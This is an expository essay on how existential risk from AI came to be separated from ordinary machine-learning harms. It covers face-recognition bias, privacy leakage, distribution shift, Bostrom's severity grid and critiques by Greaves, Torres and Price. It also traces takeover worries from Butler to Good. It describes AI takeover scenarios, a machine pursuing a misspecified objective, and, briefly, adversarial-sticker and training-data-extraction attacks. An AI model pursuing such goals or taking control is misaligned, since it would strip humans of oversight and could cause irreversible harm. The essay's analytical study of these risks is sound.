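# Existential risk from AI as a separate category: how it was distinguished from ordinary machine-learning harms

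## The harms machine learning already studied

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's long-term potential. Many researchers and some governments treat it as a separate category from the harms that machine learning has caused for years, such as biased decisions, leaked personal data, and predictions that fail in a new setting. Others think the separation is a mistake, or at least that people draw the line in the wrong place. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the familiar harms and of how the systems that cause them work.

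### Training, objectives and agents

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer supplies examples and a procedure that fits a model to them. In the most common form, as Andrus, Dean and colleagues explain in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), developers train the model on labelled examples and then measure how accurately it labels new ones. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes billions of them. Its answers are useless at first. The procedure calculates how wrong they are, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

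"How wrong" has to be a number, and the formula that produces the number is the objective function. A simple one looks like this:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, such as a photograph, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer when its parameters are $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. Training looks for parameters that make $L$ small. Anything the developers wanted but did not put into the formula or the examples has no influence on the result. Because $L$ is an average, large errors on a small group of people barely change it.

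A purely predictive system returns an answer, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. An agent acts on its surroundings, which changes the inputs it receives next. A program that plays checkers is a small agent, and Andrus and colleagues date the beginnings of machine learning to one that improved its own play in the late 1950s. Developers often train agents on a reward summed over many steps, so an action can score well solely because of what it makes possible later. Whether a system is an agent depends partly on how the model is used. A language model that predicts the next word becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that runs the code it writes or sends the emails it drafts.

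Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The word "pursues" fits agents better than predictors, but a predictor can show a mild form of the same mismatch if its training rewards average accuracy and its developers wanted a product that works for everybody.

### Unfair decisions

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. They counted errors separately for each combination of sex and skin tone. All three companies released new versions within seven months, and the last column shows the results of a repeat test in August 2018.

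| Company | Error, all faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap between those two groups | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

A customer who saw only the overall error rate would have had little reason to worry. The standard test collections also made these errors easy to miss. In one, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people, so a program could misclassify a third of them and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from some parliaments explained the result. They repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which had good image quality and represented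 both skin groups well, and found the same pattern. They were more cautious about the cause because the companies had not disclosed their training data.

These figures are old and don't describe the same companies' products today. They do show the usual repair, which is to measure each group separately, collect more balanced data, retrain, and measure again. Being audited seems to have mattered. Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which were not in the original audit, still mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018.

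Face search can put someone in jail, which misclassifying a person's sex rarely does. British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with stored custody photographs, and the software returns candidates whose similarity score passes a threshold. A mistaken match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran pictures of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 stored images. At a threshold of 0.8, when the person was not in the database, the software still returned a candidate in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

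Setting the threshold at 0.9 eliminated the false candidates, but the software then found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where it should have, down from 99.9% with no threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The government's response, described in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), was to buy a replacement algorithm and point out that two people must check every match.

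Human review of a facial recognition match depends on investigators knowing that a match is a lead and not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes investigators who did not know this. The APCC, which represents British police commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called that "more by luck than design". In the United States, individual victims have been named. Police in Florida arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 over an attempt to lure away a child, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. He was later cleared and is suing, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts his arrest as one of over a dozen such cases. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026)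 reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. In November 2026 a federal judge let another such suit proceed, holding that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

### Privacy leakage

A trained model can retain pieces of its training data. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier classifications, lists systems that memorize and leak sensitive personal data together with systems that infer private facts without consent.

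Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the leak in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and checked 1,800 to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability. Of these, 604 were copies of training text. One contained a real person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address.

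Researchers measure leakage by counting what an attacker can recover, or by asking how much better than chance an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data. The people hurt are those whose records went in, often without their knowledge. A cheap repair is to delete duplicates, since models reproduce repeated passages most readily. A stronger one is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record matters much. In its simplest form it requires, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

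$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn about one person from the finished model, and the more accuracy the noise usually costs. A developer can withdraw a leaky model and train another. Nobody can withdraw the telephone number.

### Failure under changed conditions

A model's accuracy depends on the data as well as the model, so it may fall when the model is used somewhere new. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from two American hospital systems, then tested it on unused X-rays from the same two and on X-rays from a third. They measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without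 it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.931 on X-rays from the original two systems to 0.815 on those from the third.

Part of the explanation is that a model could tell from the image, almost without error, which hospital system had taken it. About a third of the X-rays from one of the two hospital systems used for training showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. A model could therefore score well on the objective function by recognizing the hospital, which would not help patients elsewhere.

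Patients at the new site risk missed diagnoses or needless treatment. Researchers usually measure the problem as Zech and colleagues did, by comparing performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. The standard repairs are to retrain on examples from the new setting, keep monitoring after release, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Police face search has a similar problem. The National Physical Laboratory's test images were mostly sharp and well posed, but the British inspectors found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, so the 99.9% figure probably overstates the system's performance in daily use.

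### Manipulation by an attacker

Sometimes somebody changes the conditions on purpose. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A road-sign classifier then classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. To design the stickers, they kept the model's parameters fixed and searched for changes to the image that would push the model towards the wrong answer.

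Nobody was hurt, and the classifier was a research model, not one from a car on sale. In a real attack the victims would be passengers and passers-by. Researchers measure the weakness as the attacker's success rate, given some limit on how much the attacker may alter. The usual defence puts the attacker into the objective function:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

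For each example, adversarial training first finds the most damaging alteration $\delta$ up to size $r$, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it performs well despite the alteration. This helps against the kinds of alteration the developers anticipated, but an attacker can try another kind. A low rate of successful attacks last year is therefore weaker evidence of future reliability than a low error rate would be for a system that nobody is trying to fool.

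### What the cases have in common

Each family of harms has identifiable victims or potential victims. Sometimes the victim is a known individual with a lawyer, like Dillon. More often it is a group that an audit identifies statistically, whose members may never learn that a model's errors affected them. The failures also recur, so people can measure how often they happen, as with the 604 passages in 1,800 and the 9.9% of searches. A court or customer can then use that rate to check whether a repair worked. Developers can also try again after a failure. IBM could read the criticism of one version and release a better one because the first version's failure had left the world intact.

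These harms are "ordinary" in the sense that they are familiar in kind, but they are not minor. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. American crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber halted its road tests and later resumed them with changes, but the harm to Herzberg was permanent. The harms are also not always local. British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million images.

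Two research communities study these problems and more speculative ones. Under the definition Silva (2026) uses in *Whose Safety?*, the AI ethics community studies harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. It grew out of work such as Buolamwini and Gebru's on deployed products. The AI safety community works on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, often to prevent catastrophe, although the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* tied much of that agenda to everyday accidents.

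Silva argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, and not at all on how severe the harm is. The argument has some force, since a death on the road and months in jail both count as ordinary harms. If a harm can kill someone or affect millions of people and still count as ordinary, what puts a risk in a separate class?

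## The severity test: what makes a risk existential

A risk is usually called existential if the harm would reach all of humanity and nobody could ever undo it. Neither condition is enough alone. Elaine Herzberg's death was permanent, but it was one death, while a computer failure could disrupt billions of lives and be over within days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) arranged these two conditions in a grid in *Existential Risks*.

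### Bostrom's grid

One side of the grid is scope, the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. The other is intensity, how badly the harm would affect each member of the group. An endurable harm is one that people can recover from or learn to live with. A terminal harm kills its targets or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. For a single person, Bostrom counts death, a life sentence and permanent severe brain damage as terminal. The AI cases in the table are hypothetical, apart from Herzberg's death.

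| Scope | Intensity | Bostrom's example | An AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Endurable | A stolen car | A wrongful arrest after a false face match, followed by release |
| Personal | Terminal | A fatal car crash | Herzberg's death |
| Local | Endurable | A recession in one country | Biased lending by banks across one country |
| Local | Terminal | Genocide | A regime's use of autonomous weapons to wipe out a minority |
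| Global | Endurable | Thinning of the ozone layer | A week-long failure of AI systems that hospitals and banks everywhere rely on |
| Global | Terminal | Existential risk | A permanent takeover by AI systems |

The severity of a case can depend on its details. The wrongful arrest becomes terminal if it ends in a life sentence, and biased lending may ruin some families for good even if the banks replace their models next year. People would also die in the worldwide failure, but that alone would not make it terminal for humanity. Bostrom notes that a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years would both be terminal for many of their victims, but he classes them as endurable for humanity because humanity could eventually recover.

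The grid does not rank events by how wrong or terrible they are, and even genocide falls outside the existential box. This gives some support to Silva's complaint about who the victims are, since Bostrom counts the destruction of all peoples as existential but not the destruction of one. But severity, which Silva dismisses, is half of the grid's test.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and the risk is the chance of it. A global catastrophic risk is broader, covering very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. There is no agreed threshold for "very large". In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions the death of at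 least a tenth of the world's people in a single disaster, and some AI laws set far lower numbers. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the world's people, including between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but civilization did not collapse. A bloodless but permanent takeover would be existential even though it fell far below that death toll.

### Why permanent ruin counts as well as extinction

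Most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. If that loss is the main reason to single out extinction, anything else that would destroy about as much of the future belongs in the same category. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore lists three ways to destroy humanity's long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age would be terrible, but it does not meet his standard because it could end.

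Extinction is also an awkward test. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry has to be about dying out early. It also has to be about more than the species *Homo sapiens*. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines people evolving over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but few would call that a disaster.

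Greaves also gives examples of ruin without extinction. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In a third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In each case humanity survives, perhaps for as long as it would have otherwise.

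### Probability is a separate matter

Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension of how serious a risk is, but it doesn't affect which box the risk goes in. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, yet Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew at the time, they had to assign the outcome some probability.

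The severity test ignores probability, so someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in two and someone who puts it at one in a million can agree that the risk is existential. Arguments over whether AI "is an existential risk" often confuse the severity of the danger with whether it is likely enough to worry about. Risks also qualify easily. Bostrom's own list includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, so a risk's place on such a list isn't enough to decide what to spend money on.

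The probability of an existential catastrophe depends on both whether a disaster happens and whether its damage is permanent. In the interview, Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he is not sure. If the chance of such a war were 10% and the chance of no recovery afterwards were 5%, the existential risk would be 0.5%, and the other 9.5% would be the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

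### Dividing by the ability to cope

Safety engineers have their own way of taking a risk apart, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied it to AI:

$$\text{Risk}=\frac{\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

They illustrate the top line with a chemical plant. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) and give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). The same terms apply to police face search. The hazard is a false match, exposure grows with the number of searches, and people are more vulnerable where officers treat a match as proof. Lawyers, courts and compensation give people the ability to cope.

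Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. Because existential risks are permanent by definition, the two researchers conclude from the equation that the risk is "limitlessly great".

The equation can't support that conclusion, because division by zero is undefined. The closest it comes to an infinite answer is that the result grows without limit if the numerator stays fixed above zero while the denominator shrinks towards zero. But Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. Because the equation has no units, engineers can use it as a checklist to remember to think about recovery, but they can't use it to measure risk.

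Even if the equation worked as arithmetic, it would make every road crossing an infinite risk, because Herzberg had no ability to recover from her death either. It would also make risks impossible to compare. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest weighting each hazard by its probability, but 10% of infinity and 0.001% of infinity are both infinite, so cutting a risk from the first figure to the second would not reduce the expected loss. If the loss is finite, however large, the same cut reduces the expected loss by a factor of 10,000. The loss probably is finite, since Ord gives the Earth roughly another billion habitable years, and even a civilization that spread to other stars would have limited matter and energy.

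When nobody can recover afterwards, the risk can only be reduced before anything goes wrong. IBM was able to release a corrected version, but nobody could do that after a permanent takeover.

### Counting nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika's other piece of mathematics is more useful. If $p$ is the probability that a system works without failure, its "nines of reliability" are

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. Now let $p$ be the chance that humanity gets through a year without an existential catastrophe. The yearly risk is then $q=1-p=10^{-k}$. If the risk is the same every year, the catastrophe comes in year $t$ with probability $q(1-q)^{t-1}$, because humanity has to survive $t-1$ years first. The expected wait is

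$$T=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}t\,q\,(1-q)^{t-1}=\frac{1}{q}=10^{k}$$

and one more nine makes it ten times longer.

| Nines | Yearly risk | Expected years until catastrophe | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 36.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 99.0% |

These are averages, and a few very long survivals pull them up. At two nines, or a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the expected wait is 100 years, but there is about a 50% chance of a catastrophe within 69 years.

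Hendrycks and Mazeika infer that extra nines do not suffer steeply diminishing returns, unlike most safety work, where at some point the system is safe enough. The calculation supports this only under assumptions they admit are simple, including that the extra nine applies to the total risk. Suppose AI contributes 1% a year and everything else 0.5%. An extra nine for AI alone cuts its share to 0.1% and lengthens the expected wait from about 67 years to about 167, a factor of two and a half rather than ten. Removing the AI risk altogether would lengthen the wait only to 200 years.

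The other assumption, that the risk stays constant forever, matters more. Ord thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few centuries, after which humanity will either have learned to protect itself or be gone. If he is right, the goal is to maximize the chance of surviving that period. Going from one nine to two over the whole period raises that chance from 90% to 99%, and a third nine adds only 0.9 percentage points, so each nine is worth a tenth of the one before it. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on whether the danger ever passes, which can't be determined from the formula.

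It is also hard to estimate how many nines humanity has. For natural risks, there is a long record to work from. Ord notes in the interview that people have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, and he puts the actual risk below about one in a thousand per century. Bostrom warns that the record may make the risk look lower than it is, since only survivors can observe it. Risks from new technology have no such record.

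### The case for special priority

Bostrom argues for treating these risks separately because people can't learn to manage them by trial and error. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by living through many of them, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. He adds that protection against existential risks is a global public good. A country that funds it gets only a small part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others, and the generations with the most at stake can't contribute because they don't exist yet.

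The size of the loss also matters. Ord thinks the Earth alone could support trillions more human lives. If the number is one trillion, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation (the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability). Bostrom developed this reasoning in a 2013 paper, but he had already drawn a practical rule from it in 2002, called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is one that avoids existential disaster. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and he accepted that there are other moral aims.

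Ord is less persuaded than many of his colleagues by arguments from a tiny chance and a vast future population, which he says in the interview always struck him as "a bit like a trick". He offers several other reasons for concern and asks readers to accept whichever they find convincing. A catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time. It would waste what earlier generations built and handed on. A civilization that gambled with its whole future would be as reckless as a teenager who did the same. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, losing it on Earth would leave the universe with none.

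Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, needs none of this moral theory. His principle is one that safety engineers already use: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people may safely ignore it. In symbols, if looking into a danger costs $c$ and the disaster would cost $L$, it is worth looking when the probability exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{c}{L}$$

and this threshold falls as $L$ rises. Hospitals apply the principle when they admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, so as to miss very few who are. Criminal courts lean the other way because convicting an innocent person is the costlier mistake. Price's target was a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering. He argues that anyone who wants to set such a danger aside carries the heavier burden of proof, since being wrong would cost so much more in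 that direction.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real rate was nearer one in 100. For AI, Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

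AI has no obvious unit equivalent to a flight, though, and one in 10 million per year, per model and per decision are very different standards. The argument also sets a threshold only for when a concern deserves attention. It doesn't show that the concern is correct or what anyone should do about it, and $c$ includes whatever the same money and time could have done for people whom existing systems harm now. Price wants regulators to deal with both existential risk and present harms.

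### What counts as "potential"

All of this assumes that people can recognize an existential catastrophe when someone describes one. Torres doubts that they can, arguing that there is no objective fact about what humanity's potential is. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present human limits, see it in growth, intelligence and expansion. An anarcho-primitivist might see it in a return to hunting and gathering. Bostrom's 2002 paper is open to this complaint. One of his four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". By that definition, a peaceful farming society that lasted until the Sun destroyed it would be an existential disaster. This gives some support to critics who see an ideology in the concept.

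Bostrom's definition can also give the wrong answer by his own standards. Torres imagines researchers copying the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves far more intelligent, kill every human being and then flourish across the galaxy. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and achieved a great deal, so the definition, read literally, doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe. Torres suggests defining the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This fixes the example, but it writes values explicitly into the definition and doesn't specify who "we" are.

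Greaves accepts the values and tries to make the concept exact. If potential means the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She describes a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out but has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, and yet this is just the kind of event that people have in mind. If potential means how well things would go provided humanity acted as well as it could, the definition leaves out dictatorships again, because the trouble with them is that people will not act well. She concludes that potential has to mean expected value. In simplified form, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

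$$E[V]-E[V_C]>\alpha\,\big(E[V]-E[V_X]\big)$$

where $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $E[V_C]$ is its expected value if $C$ happened, $X$ is immediate painless extinction, and $\alpha$ is some large fraction. Say the future is now worth 100 in expectation and extinction is worth 0. If the dictatorship is worth 5 while it lasts and its fall would restore the full 100, the expected value under it is $0.99\times5+0.01\times100=5.95$. The loss is about 94%, and the dictatorship counts despite the way out.

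This also answers another of Torres's complaints, that a collapse lasting a billion years would not be "permanent" if recovery came in the end. The drawback is an arbitrary cut-off. Greaves says that 90% would do for $\alpha$ and that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts the arbitrariness because the concept was always vague at the edges. The vagueness hardly matters for a hostile takeover, which a transhumanist and a primitivist would both call ruin, but it matters a good deal for milder outcomes, such as a comfortable future in which people have slowly handed most decisions to machines. Whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks a good human life requires.

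A cut-off causes a further problem once people use it to set priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, describes a choice about whether to form a strong world government. It would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1% to zero, but lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse at every later time. Maxipok favours the government. To compare the options, let $P$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with subscript $b$ for doing nothing and $x$ for acting:

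$$\Delta EV=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

With $K_b=100$, the lower risk is worth $0.01\times100=1$ and the worse future costs $1\times5=5$. Humanity ends up 4 points down by following the rule.

Bostrom defends the category by arguing that it is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. If any civilization that survives tends to drift towards the best available future, a lasting loss of 5% is unrealistic. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this drift is implausible, because a secure dictator could decline to improve, and rival groups could divide the resources of space and use them well or badly. That seems right, and it is a reason against maxipok as a strict rule, but not a reason to think that existential catastrophes are less bad than Bostrom supposed.

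### Whose future counts

The trillion lives came from adding up everyone who might ever live. This reflects a view Greaves calls totalism, on which the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare in all the lives it contains. Many philosophers reject it. Some hold a person-affecting view, on which, roughly, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off for it. Others give preventing suffering such strong priority over creating happiness that an empty world might not be bad. Some add that humans harm animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement.

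Ord's reply, that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, holds on almost any of these views. But it doesn't by itself justify a sharp distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a disaster that kills 99% of them is 99% as bad as one that kills them all, so extinction is the worst point on a continuous scale. A sharp distinction requires giving some weight to future people, or to the survival of what humanity has built.

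Permanent takeover differs from extinction in that future people would exist and would live under it. Greaves expects that even those who don't think extinction is very bad would count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

Price's threshold keeps falling as the number of people at risk grows, without ever reaching a minimum. If one chance in 100,000 was the limit for a crew of seven, the proportional limit for eight billion people would be about one in 100 trillion, and nobody runs anything to that standard. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens some vast harm if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't rule the threat out completely, and he can always name a harm large enough to outweigh the small probability you assign to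 it.

One way out is to put a ceiling on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers theories in which total wellbeing passes through a function that flattens out:

$$V=f\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$, and $f$ always rises but never exceeds some maximum. A mugger who promises ever greater benefits therefore soon has almost no more value to offer. But the value of an action then depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and on distant planets. If that background is large, people can only affect a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve, so the view has almost the same practical implications as a theory with no maximum. It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit, because a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. Without such a limit, the mugger can threaten ever greater harms instead of promising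 benefits.

Price grants that the objection is reasonable in general and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He denies that it applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited some single-digit percentage estimates for the coming century. Even at 1%, the expected deaths would be 80 million, counting only people now alive. This is the best of the replies, but it makes the priority of AI risk depend on whether 1% is anywhere near right, and people disagree widely about that.

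Choosing a particular project also involves very small numbers. A research grant might lower the risk by one part in a billion, which would save eight lives in expectation among people now living and make a cheap grant a bargain. But nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

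## How machine takeover became a category of risk, 1863 to 2009

People wrote about machines taking over from humanity long before Bostrom defined existential risk. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler through the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the statistician I. J. Good. The connection is partly real, since Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler and later writers quoted Good. But the four men expected different things to go wrong, and none of them distinguished the danger of takeover from the other harms that machines might do.

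### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution, which Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler wrote that in the course of ages people would find themselves "the inferior race".

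Butler expected machines to keep people alive, because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, and to treat them about as well as people treat horses and dogs. He thought humans might even be better off. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and if readers thought this impossible, he took it as proof that their servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke (at one point he imagines people longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but its argument about dependence is serious and doesn't require machines to be hostile. The comfortable demotion he described is one of the milder outcomes that the severity test doesn't clearly classify.

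In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing discussed a more specific machine, the digital computer. He believed that a suitable program could make one behave like a brain, though the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Such a machine might think better than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity. People don't worry about that because it would take millions of years, but he thought that if machines superseded humanity at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

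Turing raised this danger while explaining why people dislike the idea of thinking machines, a dislike he counted among the irrational arguments against them. He still conceded that the danger "can give us anxiety". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, presented on a radio discussion programme at about the same time, he went further and said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as they do in *Erewhon*, the novel into which Butler had worked his letter.

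Turing also said in the BBC talk that a machine does only what people order it to do, but that people needn't know what their orders will lead to, any more than someone planting a seed has to understand germination. He was defending the idea that machines can be original. Nine years later Wiener made much the same observation as a warning.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he began with IBM's checkers program, which is also where Andrus and colleagues begin the history of machine learning. Such a program gives numerical weights to features of a position, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. It then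 reviews past games and adjusts the weights to those that best distinguish wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat its programmer. Wiener pointed out that by then the programmer might no longer understand the purpose of many of its moves.

Wiener then described what could happen outside a game. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a government lets a learning machine decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. The machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

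For both cases, Wiener advised that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want and not just something that resembles it. Turing's idea of turning off the power would not be enough, because people also have to know when to do it, and a fast machine may do the damage before they understand what it is doing. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

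Wiener treated the bankrupt owner and the destroyed nation as victims of the same mistake. On his account, the outcomes differ only because one machine controls a bottle factory and the other controls weapons. A boundary between ordinary and existential risk could be drawn there, but Wiener didn't draw it. The shared mistake is a good reason to study the two risks together, and he described it while thinking about a learning system that already existed. He also didn't rank the danger against lost jobs, although in *The Human Use of Human Beings* he had predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

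### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

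The explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow would happen only if the improvements didn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, the next 110, the one after that 115 and then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none reaches 120. The gains may well hold up as the remaining problems get harder, but Good's definition doesn't guarantee that they will.

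I. J. Good was also wrong about when somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the century.

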